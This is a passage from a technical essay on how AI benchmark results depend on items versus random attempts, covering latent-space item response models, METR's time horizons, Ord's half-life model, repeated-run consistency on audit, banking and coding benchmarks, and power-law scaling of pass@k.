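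Restarting the model between items does not guarantee that its results on them are independent. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that the independence assumption is not about memory. Ten items may all depend on one skill, and a model that lacks it will fail all ten however often an evaluator restarts it.

One remedy is to give each model several abilities. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports evidence for two planning abilities where a simple fit would use one. Extra abilities do not always help, though. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results with them than with one ability per benchmark.

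The latent space item response model (LSIRM), which Luo and colleagues apply to 1,348 language models, takes a different approach. It places every model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds of success = model's overall level + item's easiness − distance on the map.

If the first two terms add up to 2, a model at a distance of 0.5 has an 82 per cent chance of solving the item, while a model with the same overall level at a distance of 4 has a 12 per cent chance. This is called *model–item interaction*, and it allows an item to be easy for one model and hard for another with the same overall level.

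The Phi and DeepSeek models show interactions of this kind. Phi scored 92 per cent on adjective-order questions and DeepSeek scored 56 per cent, but on geometric shapes Phi scored 22 per cent and DeepSeek 56 per cent. Luck on individual questions is very unlikely to explain a 36-point gap over 250 adjective questions. Researchers can therefore detect lasting differences between models by grouping similar items, even with one response per item.

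Some of these differences don't reflect skill. BBH includes 250 yes-or-no puzzles called Web of Lies. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 puzzles right where the correct answer was "Yes" and all 128 wrong where it was "No". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores of 49 and 51 per cent look like random guessing. The records do not include the answers they chose, but a model that always answered "Yes" and one that always answered "No" would produce these perfect per-item patterns without solving any of the puzzles.

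Luo and colleagues estimated how much each model's score depends on which answer happens to be correct. Removing this effect moved Phi from 396th to 814th among the 1,348 models and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The new ranking is not necessarily more accurate, because a similar adjustment in the smaller experiment made the ranking agree less well with one based on the full text of the answers.

To test whether the map captures anything real, they hid about a tenth of the responses of 100 models and predicted them from the rest. They started with a fit that already allowed each model to be better or worse at each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map reduced the log loss, which penalizes wrong predictions more when they are confident, from 0.354 to 0.332, with an improvement in all ten repetitions. Luck on a single attempt can't be predicted from a model's other answers, so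 the improvement must come from lasting differences in which items each model tends to get right. The variation that remains unpredictable may not all be luck, because a model may reliably recall an isolated fact that has no bearing on any other item in the test.

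## How the patterns arise: random slips and missing skills

A model can fail an item because it slips on that attempt or because it lacks a skill the item requires. It may not slip again on the next attempt, but it will still lack the skill.

### Ten steps in a row

To fix a bug, an agent has to find the right file, understand the fault, change the code and test the result, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil the whole attempt. If a task needs n steps and each succeeds with chance q, independently of the others, then

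p = q^n.

| Chance of success per step (q) | Ten-step task | Hundred-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 5% | practically 0 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

A model that gets each step right about three times in four solves a ten-step task on about 5 per cent of attempts. It can do every step, and which attempts succeed is a matter of chance. A test made up of such tasks would produce the per-attempt pattern.

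Small gains in the success rate per step, q, can sharply raise a low success rate on the whole task, p. On a task of n steps, increasing q by 1 per cent of its value increases p by roughly n per cent of its value. On a ten-step task, halving the failure rate per step from 26 to 13 per cent raises p from 5 to 25 per cent, and halving it again raises p to 51 per cent. On a hundred-step task, raising q from 97 to 98 per cent raises p from 5 to 13 per cent.

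*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same equation to calculate how long a chain a model can complete half the time. The length is the logarithm of 0.5 divided by the logarithm of q, which is 69 steps when q is 99 per cent and 138 when it is 99.5. The half-point gain doubles the length of the chain, though it would look negligible on a test of single steps.

Real models don't follow the equation exactly, because their accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that don't reason before answering. The model Qwen3, in its reasoning mode, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn.

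Correcting slips has the same effect as raising q. If a model with a q of 0.74 notices and repairs half of its slips, its effective q is 0.87, and it solves the ten-step task five times as often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of better correction in METR's records of failed attempts. An early version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. But o1 gave up too soon in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, and the tasks it failed were harder.

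### A step that never works

Now suppose that nine of the ten steps succeed 99 per cent of the time and the tenth needs a fact, tool or method that the model doesn't have. Every attempt fails, so p is zero, and it stays at zero even if the other nine steps improve to 99.9 per cent. If the model acquires the missing skill and uses it as reliably as the others, p jumps to 90 per cent, with no rare successes beforehand. A test in which some items need a missing skill and the rest contain only reliable steps would produce the per-item pattern.

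One missing tool can affect many items at once. OSWorld tests whether models can operate a desktop computer from what is on the screen, and its developers traced 75 per cent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* suggests that poor tools may be one reason models could handle only much shorter tasks on OSWorld than in software or mathematics. It adds that poor tools may not explain the models' poor results on WebArena, where they can read a web page's underlying structure instead of an image.

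Clicking also shows that the two mechanisms are not sharply distinct. A model whose clicks always land to the left of a small button fails on every attempt, while one whose clicks scatter around the button occasionally hits it.

A success probability of 5 per cent can also come from a single weak step. If a model thinks of the right method once in twenty attempts and carries it out almost perfectly, p is about 5 per cent, the same as for ten steps that each succeed with probability 0.74. Halving the slips in the rest of the work would then make almost no difference. In the records of failed attempts, ten shaky steps produce failures spread along the chain, while with one weak step nearly all the failures occur in the same place.

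### METR's 50 per cent time horizon

If failures come from slips in a chain, longer tasks should fail more often. METR's time horizon measures how quickly success falls with length. Kwa and colleagues timed skilled professionals on software tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. AI agents then made about eight attempts at each task. (METR's current procedure is six.)

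For each model, METR fits the curve

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. This is a relative of the Rasch curve, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. When β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20 per cent chance on tasks four times as long.

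The tasks come in families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so that large families do not dominate. METR estimates error margins with a bootstrap, in which a computer draws families at random from the original list, with repeats allowed, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It then refits the curve to the new set of results. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95 per cent of the resulting horizons form the confidence interval.

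The fit uses only the share of successes on each task, so it cannot distinguish between the two readings of "50 per cent". Suppose a model makes eight attempts at each of ten equally weighted two-hour tasks. It might solve five of the tasks every time and never solve the other five, or it might solve each of the ten on four of its eight attempts. Both cases give 40 successes in 80 attempts at the same task length, so the fitted curve is the same.

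Only the error margin differs. In the first case, only redrawing the tasks changes the average, by about 16 percentage points. In the second, only redrawing the attempts changes it, by about 6 points.

### Half the tasks or half the attempts

In METR's figures for tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. These tasks are close to the model's horizon, which was then 2 hours 17 minutes. If it solved each task in the mixed third on three of six attempts, two attempts chosen at random on the same task would both succeed one time in five. They would always both succeed on the tasks it always solved and never on those it never solved, so the average across all the tasks is roughly 40 per cent.

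The figure would be 25 per cent if every task had a 50 per cent chance of success, and 50 per cent if half the tasks always succeeded and half never did. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.6. It would be higher if the tasks in the mixed third differed from one another, because two attempts at a task agree least often when three of the six succeed. For GPT-5, then, "half the tasks" is more accurate than "half the attempts", though a third of the tasks do not fit that description.

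The same holds across models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In 83 per cent of cases, a system's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed. If the chance of success had depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human, this would have happened in about 60 per cent of cases, mostly on tasks much shorter or much longer than the system's horizon. The higher observed figure means that tasks that take humans equally long differ in difficulty for AI.

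METR has also published success rates on individual public tasks for two Claude models from Anthropic. Opus 4.5 scored below 100 per cent on six of the tasks. The results for the later Opus 4.6 follow.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Local research (which does worse) | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic regression (level 2) | 0% | 83% |
| Training a small chat model | 0% | 100% |
| Getting a language model to solve Rust coding problems | 25% | 100% |
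| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing an embedding | 50% | 100% |

The two success rates that rose from zero to high levels seem to reflect missing skills that the later model had acquired. The counts cannot confirm this, because eight failures in eight attempts are compatible with any success rate up to about 31 per cent.

A few such tasks can change the horizon a lot. Leaving out the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of the model's gains on research tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.

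### Ord's half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed that slips alone might explain the decline in success with length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes a constant *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time for an agent that has not failed yet. Each model then has a half-life, like a radioactive element:

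chance of success = 0.5^(t/h).

This is the chain-of-steps equation with length measured in human minutes instead of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so a model with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work.

The model also predicts the gap between METR's 50 and 80 per cent horizons. An AI with an 80 per cent chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³, or 51 per cent, chance of completing three of the same length in a row, so its 80 per cent horizon should be about a third of its 50 per cent horizon. More precisely, the ratio is the logarithm of 0.8 divided by the logarithm of 0.5, or 0.322. The same formula puts the 99 per cent horizon at about one-seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon.

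A longer web version, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), adds that halving the hazard at every point doubles the horizon at every success rate. Kwa and colleagues had found that the 50 and 80 per cent horizons doubled at almost the same pace, every 207 and 204 days respectively. If a model solves a task 5 per cent of the time, halving the hazard raises its success rate to 22 per cent, and halving it again raises the rate to 47 per cent.

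The predicted ratio was roughly right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used. Its 50 and 80 per cent horizons were 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's revised figures, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* quotes, are about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 per cent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. For Opus 4.6, METR estimates horizons of 12 hours and about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of only 0.10.

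Part of that gap may come from the shape of METR's curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the fit. This lengthens the 50 per cent horizon and shortens the 80 per cent one. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50 per cent horizon became 9 hours and the 80 per cent horizon a little over 2 hours. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent one rose to between a fifth and a quarter, still below Ord's third.

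The time a task takes a human is also an imperfect measure of how many steps it has. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Under a constant hazard, a model with a 90 per cent chance on a two-minute task would have a 21 per cent chance on a thirty-minute one.

Video questions fit the rule even less well. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 per cent of questions correctly on videos under 2 minutes and 67 per cent on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If the number of steps had grown with the length of the video, accuracy on the longer videos would have been below 5 per cent, leaving aside lucky guesses. METR's explanation is that questions about longer videos do not take more steps to answer.

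### The longest tasks that models solve are the easier ones

Even if every task had a constant hazard, the average success rate over tasks would follow Ord's curve only if all tasks had the same hazard. Ord raised this objection in a footnote to his essay. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a model has a half-life of 4 hours on the easy tasks and 30 minutes on the hard ones.

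| Human time | Easy kind | Hard kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

Squaring the one-hour average predicts 30 per cent at two hours, but the actual average is 38. Squaring the two-hour average predicts 15 per cent at four hours, but the actual average is 25. The hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, although each task's hazard is constant. Hard tasks make up 23 per cent of the successes at one hour and under 1 per cent at four hours, so almost all the long tasks the model completes are easy ones.

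This mixture has a 50 per cent horizon of 72 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 18 minutes, a ratio of 0.26. A constant hazard on every task can therefore produce a ratio near a quarter, such as the one first measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall during a task, and the fitted hazard fell for every model. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any curve of METR's form with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that differ in difficulty but each have a constant hazard. The same curve could also come from tasks on which the hazard rises, so success rates at different task lengths cannot show whether the hazard falls during a task.

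*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a reply to Ord's first essay, derives METR's curve from a different mechanism, in which a long task is as hard as its hardest part. Each unit of a task's length gets one random number, and the model gets a quantity of random numbers that reflects its ability. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest. The chance of success then follows METR's formula exactly, with β equal to 1. For most of the models checked, β was between 0.7 and 1.1.

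This mechanism can also fit either reading. The outcome depends on luck if the task and the model draw new numbers on every attempt, but if they keep the same numbers, the model always succeeds or always fails.

### Two successes in a row

Repeated attempts allow a sharper test. If a task has a constant hazard, the chance of completing it twice in a row equals the chance of completing a task of the same kind that is twice as long once. This holds for easy and hard tasks, so it also holds for any mix of them that stays the same at every length. If hazards are constant, the horizon for two successes in a row must therefore be exactly half the ordinary horizon, whereas in the pure per-item pattern the two horizons would be equal.

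Zhao applied this test to METR's records. For models with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the horizon for two successes was between 1.2 and 1.7 times shorter than the ordinary one, rather than the 2 times that constant hazards would give. Other work that Zhao cites required four successes in a row and found horizons about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average, where constant hazards would give 4. Repeated attempts at a task agree more often than random slips would produce, even after accounting for a mix of easy and hard tasks.

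The figures below give the chance, under each mechanism, that two attempts at a task as long as the model's horizon both succeed. They are calculated from the sources' formulas and estimates.

| Mechanism or data | Chance that both attempts succeed |
|---|---|
| All tasks of that length equally hard | 25% |
| Hardest-part model, with new numbers for the model but not the task | 33% |
| Constant hazards, mixed to match GPT-5's curve | 37% |
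| GPT-5, from METR's thirds | about 40% |
| GPT-5, from Zhao's estimates | 44% (40 to 46%) |
| Half the tasks always solved, half never | 50% |

Attempts might agree for reasons unrelated to the tasks. For example, if METR launches several attempts together and a server fault stops them all, each counts as a failure. To check for this, Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs of attempts from different batches and got nearly the same result for GPT-5.

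The evidence is weaker for tasks with measured human times. In METR's newer data, nine of the ten models with long horizons had 95 per cent intervals that excluded a halving. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, dropping those with estimated times, none of the ten did. Having fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the typical estimate across all models also moved closer to a halving.

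A hazard that falls during a task would shorten the horizon by more than half. No model's interval lay entirely in that range, so repeated attempts do not support Ord's revised view, although they do not rule it out for every model.

Two explanations remain for the high agreement between attempts. The hazard may rise during a task, as it would if early errors led to later ones. Or longer tasks may become harder for AI faster than their human time suggests. Missing skills would have that effect, because a longer task has more places where the model might need something it lacks, and it would fail there on every attempt. (Zhao's calculation assumes the same mixture of difficulties at every length, so it does not model this case directly.)

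METR's data cannot separate these explanations because each task appears at only one length. Zhao proposes testing models repeatedly on the opening part of a task, then on a longer part, then on the whole task. If a model lacked a skill, no attempt would get past the point where the task requires it, whereas random slips would end attempts at different points.

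## What repeated runs of recent models show

METR's tasks take from minutes to many hours, but its three-way split for GPT-5 came only from tasks within a single range of lengths. Other researchers have run models eight, ten or 32 times on tests of auditing, banking, programming and command-line work. Their counts show how much the pattern of successes can differ between models with the same average.

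### Three models that pass 28 or 29 per cent of audit tasks

*FinancialAuditBench* gives agents 45 tasks like those junior auditors do when checking a company's accounts. In each task, the agent searches the records of an invented company and fills in a spreadsheet called a workpaper. It passes only if the workpaper meets all the criteria that apply, about ten per task. Eleven models each attempted every task eight times, starting in a fresh workspace each time.

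Three of the models have nearly the same average: GLM-5.2 from Zhipu AI passed 29.4 per cent of its attempts, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI 28.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 27.5 per cent. Their pass^8 values, as mentioned earlier, are 16, 0 and 18 per cent, and their pass@8 values are 58, 58 and 44 per cent. With 45 tasks, these percentages convert to whole numbers:

- GLM-5.2 passed 7 tasks every time, 19 some of the time and 19 never.
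- Kimi K3 passed no task every time, 26 some of the time and 19 never.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 8 tasks every time, 12 some of the time and 25 never.

Gemini is the closest of the three to Model A. Kimi is much like Model C, since its 104 successes fall on 26 tasks, an average of four out of eight attempts on each. GLM passes as many tasks at least once as Kimi does, and nearly as many on all eight attempts as Gemini does, so neither pass@8 nor pass^8 alone would distinguish it from both.

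The unmet criteria must be concentrated on particular tasks, although the averages alone look like the result of random slips spread evenly over the tasks. Each of the three models met between 86 and 88 per cent of the criteria. If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each with probability 0.88, independently of the others, it meets all ten 28 per cent of the time. But a model with a 28 per cent chance of passing each task on each attempt would have a pass@8 of 93 per cent, far above the 44 to 58 per cent that these models reached.

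Some types of task are much harder than others. Averaged over all eleven models, the pass rate was 95 per cent for checking that the list of journal entries was complete, 8 per cent for revenue and 4 per cent for accounts receivable (money that customers owe). The 45 tasks consist of eight types of workpaper repeated across six invented companies, so they test fewer than 45 separate skills. Auditors who reviewed the failures also found habits that could make an agent fail every attempt at a task. For example, some agents read only the most obvious document and concluded that the details they needed were missing, although a fuller record contained them.

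Models with equal averages can also differ in consistency at higher success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both passed about 44 per cent of their attempts. Sol passed 8 tasks every time and 29 at least once, while Astra passed 6 every time and 34 at least once.

These figures depend on the settings as well as the model. Most of the models ran at medium reasoning effort, but GLM ran at high. Raising Astra's effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its average from 24 to 71 per cent. The 71 per cent is close to the 76 per cent of tasks that Astra passed at least once in eight medium-effort attempts, but the published averages do not show whether the two figures reflect success on the same tasks.

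### Results from five studies

Four other studies allow a comparison across different kinds of work.

Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, tested a coding agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a Google model small enough to run on one graphics card. (This study is separate from Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR's data.) Each task is a reported problem in a public Python project, and the agent succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. The agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, in two sessions of four attempts each. AI agents did most of the experimental work and analysis, under a human owner who approved the releases. The outcome of every run is public.

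*Bank-World* has 25 banking tasks that an agent completes from one instruction, and 25 conversational tasks in which it works with a bank employee played by another language model. The employee supplies information, approves payments and changes instructions. Four models made eight attempts at every task.

Bjarnason and colleagues made ten runs on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of fixing real software, and reported pass@5 and pass^5 for two combinations of model and harness.

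*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with the much larger GLM-5.2 on command-line work. Each model made 32 attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and each of the 100 in TBLite, an easier set.

| Test and model | Items | Average | k | pass@k | pass^k | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: GLM-5.2 | 45 | 29.4% | 8 | 58% | 16% | 0.59 |
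| Audit: Kimi K3 | 45 | 28.9% | 8 | 58% | 0% | 0.42 |
| Audit: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45 | 27.5% | 8 | 44% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Python fixes: Gemma 4 E4B | 128 | 19.5% | 8 | 35% | 8% | 0.66 |
| Banking conversations: Grok 4.7 | 25 | 36.5% | 8 | 88% | 0% | 0.12 |
| Banking conversations: Gemini 4 Argon | 25 | 36.5% | 8 | 76% | 4% | 0.30 |
| Banking conversations: Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 44.0% | 8 | 72% | 8% | 0.41 |
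| Banking conversations: GPT-6.1 Sol | 25 | 42.5% | 8 | 56% | 20% | 0.75 |
| SWE-bench Verified: DeepSWE-preview | 500 | 34.4% | 5 | 52.9% | 15.5% | about 0.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified: Devstral-2 | 500 | 63.5% | 5 | 76.2% | 49.1% | about 0.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Qwen3.5-9B | 89 | 21.6% | 32 | 56.2% | not given | about 0.55 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1: Tmax-9B | 89 | 31.5% | 32 | 61.8% | not given | about 0.65 |
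| TBLite: Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 42.0% | 32 | 85.0% | not given | about 0.5 |
| TBLite: GLM-5.2 | 100 | 72.8% | 32 | 92.0% | not given | about 0.7 |

The published average and pass^2 determine the intraclass correlation for the audit and banking tests. The audit figures could be off by 0.02 or 0.03 because the published values are rounded. For the Python fixes, Nguyen reports that variation within tasks makes up 34 per cent of the total variance, so differences between tasks make up the other 66 per cent.

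The values marked "about" are less certain. They come from fitting a beta distribution to the published average and pass@k, and to pass^k where available. For DeepSWE-preview, a beta distribution with an intraclass correlation of 0.6 gives a pass@5 of 54 per cent and a pass^5 of 17 per cent, close to the measured 52.9 and 15.5. A cruder estimate of the correlation, based on the spread of the model's ten run totals, is 0.5.

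None of the fourteen rows is close to either extreme. Twelve lie between 0.4 and 0.75, all except those for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon on the banking conversations. Differences between items therefore usually account for about half the variance or more.

The lowest average of any model in the table is 19.5 per cent, so the evidence about models that score 5 per cent is indirect.

### The same tasks and different patterns

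The banking conversations give the clearest evidence that the pattern depends on the model as well as the test. GPT-6.1 Sol had a slightly higher average success rate than Grok 4.7, but it passed 14 tasks at least once, compared with Grok's 22. Sol passed five tasks every time, while Grok failed every task at least once.

Each model could be reliable on a task that the other failed. One task involved holding funds and then arranging to verify who should receive them. Sol passed all eight attempts at it, and Grok failed all eight. Another task required the agent to carry a changed instruction into every record, and Grok passed six attempts while Sol passed none. With only 25 tasks, the 95 per cent interval for a model's average is about 18 to 34 points wide, but a difference of eight in the number of tasks solved at least once is hard to attribute to chance.

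The harness can also change the pattern. With the minimal nano-agent harness, Devstral-2 solved 63.5 per cent of the SWE-bench repairs, and its results fit an intraclass correlation of about 0.7. With the R2E-Gym harness and the temperature at zero, it solved 35.4 per cent on a single attempt and 60.3 per cent within five attempts, which fits a correlation of about 0.5. DeepSWE-preview solved nearly as many on average in R2E-Gym, 34.4 per cent, but only 52.9 per cent within five attempts. Its developers had trained it in that harness, which may explain why its results were more consistent, although the two models differ in many other ways.

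Training can move a model towards the per-item pattern without adding to the items it can solve. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. On TBLite it averaged 55.1 per cent, compared with 42.0 for the original, but in 32 attempts it solved 84 of the 100 tasks at least once and the original solved 85. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the trained version's average was 10 points higher, and it solved 55 tasks at least once, compared with 50 for the original.

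A high pass@32 does not mean that a user benefits from it. Suvarna and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to pick the best of its own 32 attempts at each TBLite task, without access to the official grader. Its choices passed 54 per cent of the time, although at least one attempt succeeded on 85 per cent of the tasks.

### Why the same items keep failing

In several of the banking tasks, models made the same mistake nearly every time, whereas random failure would produce different mistakes on different attempts. One task asks the agent to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, one of whom has also been assigned an unpaid debt worth $275. Opus and Sol each divided the cash correctly in all eight attempts. Gemini never did and Grok did once, and all fifteen of their failures produced identical wrong payments, consistent with leaving the $275 out of the calculation. The agents had read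 about the debt, so the error was in how they treated it.

In another task, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check. In the attempt that *Bank-World* traces in detail, the agent read how much the customer had already borrowed but left it out when calculating the remaining credit. More attempts by any of the models might well have failed the same way.

Other failures depend on chance, and a task can combine both kinds. In one task, after a truck is sold, the agent has to repay the loan, divide the remaining money as the customer wishes and report accurately whether the bank has released the title. Opus divided the money correctly in all eight attempts but described the title correctly in only four. Sol described the title correctly every time but divided the money correctly only twice, and both of those attempts failed because the amount paid did not match the approved amount.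 Opus passed the full task twice, and Sol never passed it.

The coding agent also tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly. In eight attempts at each of the 128 tasks, it never solved 83, solved 35 some of the time and solved 10 every time. If every attempt had had the same 19.5 per cent chance of success, about 23 tasks would have gone unsolved and practically none would have been solved every time. The agent had 103 successes in the four runs of one session and 97 in the four runs of the other, and the number of successes per task in the two sessions had a correlation of 0.92.

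In a smaller check in the same work, the agent attempted one list of 24 tasks in nine recorded runs. It succeeded on 15 per cent of its attempts, and every success came from the same six tasks. If the agent had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its successes would have been spread over about 19 of them.

More time would not have helped much, because 93 per cent of the coding agent's failures on Nguyen's workstation ended with the agent submitting a fix that the tests rejected, and only 0.4 per cent ended at the time limit. A larger version of the model, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, could do some of the tasks that the small one could not. Of 26 tasks that both attempted, various agents using the larger model solved 11 at least once, including all five that the small agent solved.

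The terminal tests include sharper contrasts of this kind. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 attempts at registering a model with the tool MLflow, and GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. On a task to authenticate users over a live connection, Qwen failed all 32 attempts and GLM passed 26. One model can therefore show the per-attempt pattern at a very low p on an item that another model passes on most attempts.

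### Differences between domains

The coding studies show stronger per-item patterns than most of the banking studies, but the two groups also differ in models, harnesses and graders. *Bank-World* offers a cleaner comparison because the same four models did both its conversational and its single-instruction tasks. For three of them, the intraclass correlation was lower on the conversational tasks: 0.30 versus 0.41 for Gemini, 0.41 versus 0.62 for Opus and 0.12 versus 0.22 for Grok. The conversational tasks involve extra luck because a simulated employee words each reply differently. For Sol, however, the correlation was higher on the conversational tasks, at 0.75 versus 0.56. The two sets of tasks also differ in content, so the conversation may not be the cause of these differences.

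Inconsistent grading could make a model look less consistent than it is. *Bank-World* uses a language model to judge part of each result, and a second judge agreed on whether the whole task had passed in 98 to 99 per cent of attempts. Random disagreement is therefore too rare to explain Grok's mixed results on 22 of the 25 tasks. The two judges could share a bias, but a bias that affected every attempt the same way would make the outcomes more consistent.

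The choice of tasks affects every row. If test designers remove the tasks that every model finds easy and those that no model can do, the remaining items differ less in difficulty, and the same model will look more like Model B. Adding very easy and very hard tasks has the opposite effect. TBLite was designed to suit smaller models, and Qwen3.5-9B's results on it fit a slightly lower intraclass correlation than its results on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In the coding study, the reference solution to every task passed the tests, so every permanent failure was on a task that could be solved. However, the tasks come from a limited set of Python projects, and success rates in the larger projects ranged from 7 to 34 per cent.

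An agent can also fail eight times on an item it is able to solve. If p is 10 per cent, all eight attempts fail 43 per cent of the time. In Nguyen's study, two modified versions of the agent each made four more attempts at each of the 83 unsolved tasks. They succeeded in 10 of 664 attempts, on seven different tasks. Nguyen does not attribute these successes to the modifications, because the original agent might have done the same with eight more attempts. The other 76 tasks remained unsolved after 16 attempts each, but p could still be as high as about 17 per cent on any one of them.

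### The long tail of small probabilities

Besides the items that a model solves fairly often and those it can never solve, there may be many with a tiny but nonzero p. There is a hint of this in the audit results, where the increase in GLM-5.2's pass@k from seven to eight attempts implies that it passed five to eight tasks exactly once in eight attempts. Finding out how small p gets would take far more attempts.

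In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made up to 10,000 attempts per item. They found that pass@k kept rising as the number of attempts grew over several orders of magnitude, often along a smooth curve. On that curve, the negative logarithm of pass@k follows a *power law*, which means that each tenfold increase in attempts divides it by the same factor. When pass@k is close to 1, its negative natural logarithm is nearly equal to the share of items still unsolved. At a pass@k of 90 per cent, the logarithm gives 0.105 and the unsolved share is 0.1. In this range, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore divides the unsolved share by roughly the same factor.

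Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out a puzzle in this result: the average chance of failure across items falls as a power law, even though the chance for each item falls exponentially, which is much faster. The chance that one item is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−pk) when p is small. If p is 10 per cent, the chance of no success is 35 per cent after 10 attempts and about 0.003 per cent after 100.

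Their answer is that p varies across items. Suppose half of the items in a test have a p of 10 per cent, a quarter have 1 per cent, an eighth have 0.1 per cent, and so on. The average success rate is then 5.3 per cent, close to that of Models A, B and C. The shares of items still unsolved are as follows.

| Attempts | Items with p = 10% | Items with p = 1% | Items with p = 0.1% | All items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
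| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 65% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 37% | 90% | 33% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 37% | 16% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 8% |

Each group disappears quickly once the number of attempts passes 1/p, but by then the next group has barely begun to shrink. The total unsolved follows a power law, halving with every tenfold increase in attempts. For comparison, after 100 attempts Model B would have 0.6 per cent of its items unsolved and Model A would have 95 per cent.

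The general result needs only a short calculation. Suppose that near zero the density of p (the height of its distribution curve) is close to C × p^(b − 1), for some positive constants C and b. Averaging e^(−pk) over this density gives

share unsolved after k attempts ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that depends only on b. The reason is that after k attempts the unsolved items are mostly those with a p below about 1/k, and the share of items below 1/k is itself proportional to k^(−b). In the example above, b is 0.30, because 10^0.30 is 2.

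Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, so the average follows a power law in the number of attempts exactly when the density of p near zero is a power law, and the two share the exponent b. The shape of the pass@k curve at large k is therefore evidence about the hardest items the model can solve. It gives almost no information about the easy items, which the model solves within the first few attempts.

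The test on mathematics used 128 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 10,000 recorded attempts per problem by models from the Pythia family. With more attempts, the failure rate on individual problems fell exponentially, as the formula predicts, while the average over the problems followed a power law. As expected, the power law came from a tail of problems with very low success probabilities. Some of the successes on those problems may be lucky guesses, since the grading compares final answers and many answers are small whole numbers.

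For a beta distribution, the exponent b is α, so retries help far more under one of the earlier two beta distributions with a mean of 5 per cent than under the other. With α = 1 and β = 19, ten times as many attempts eventually leave one-tenth as many items unsolved. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.95, ten times as many attempts eventually leave 89 per cent as many. No item in the second model is impossible, but most have a p so small that retries are almost useless.

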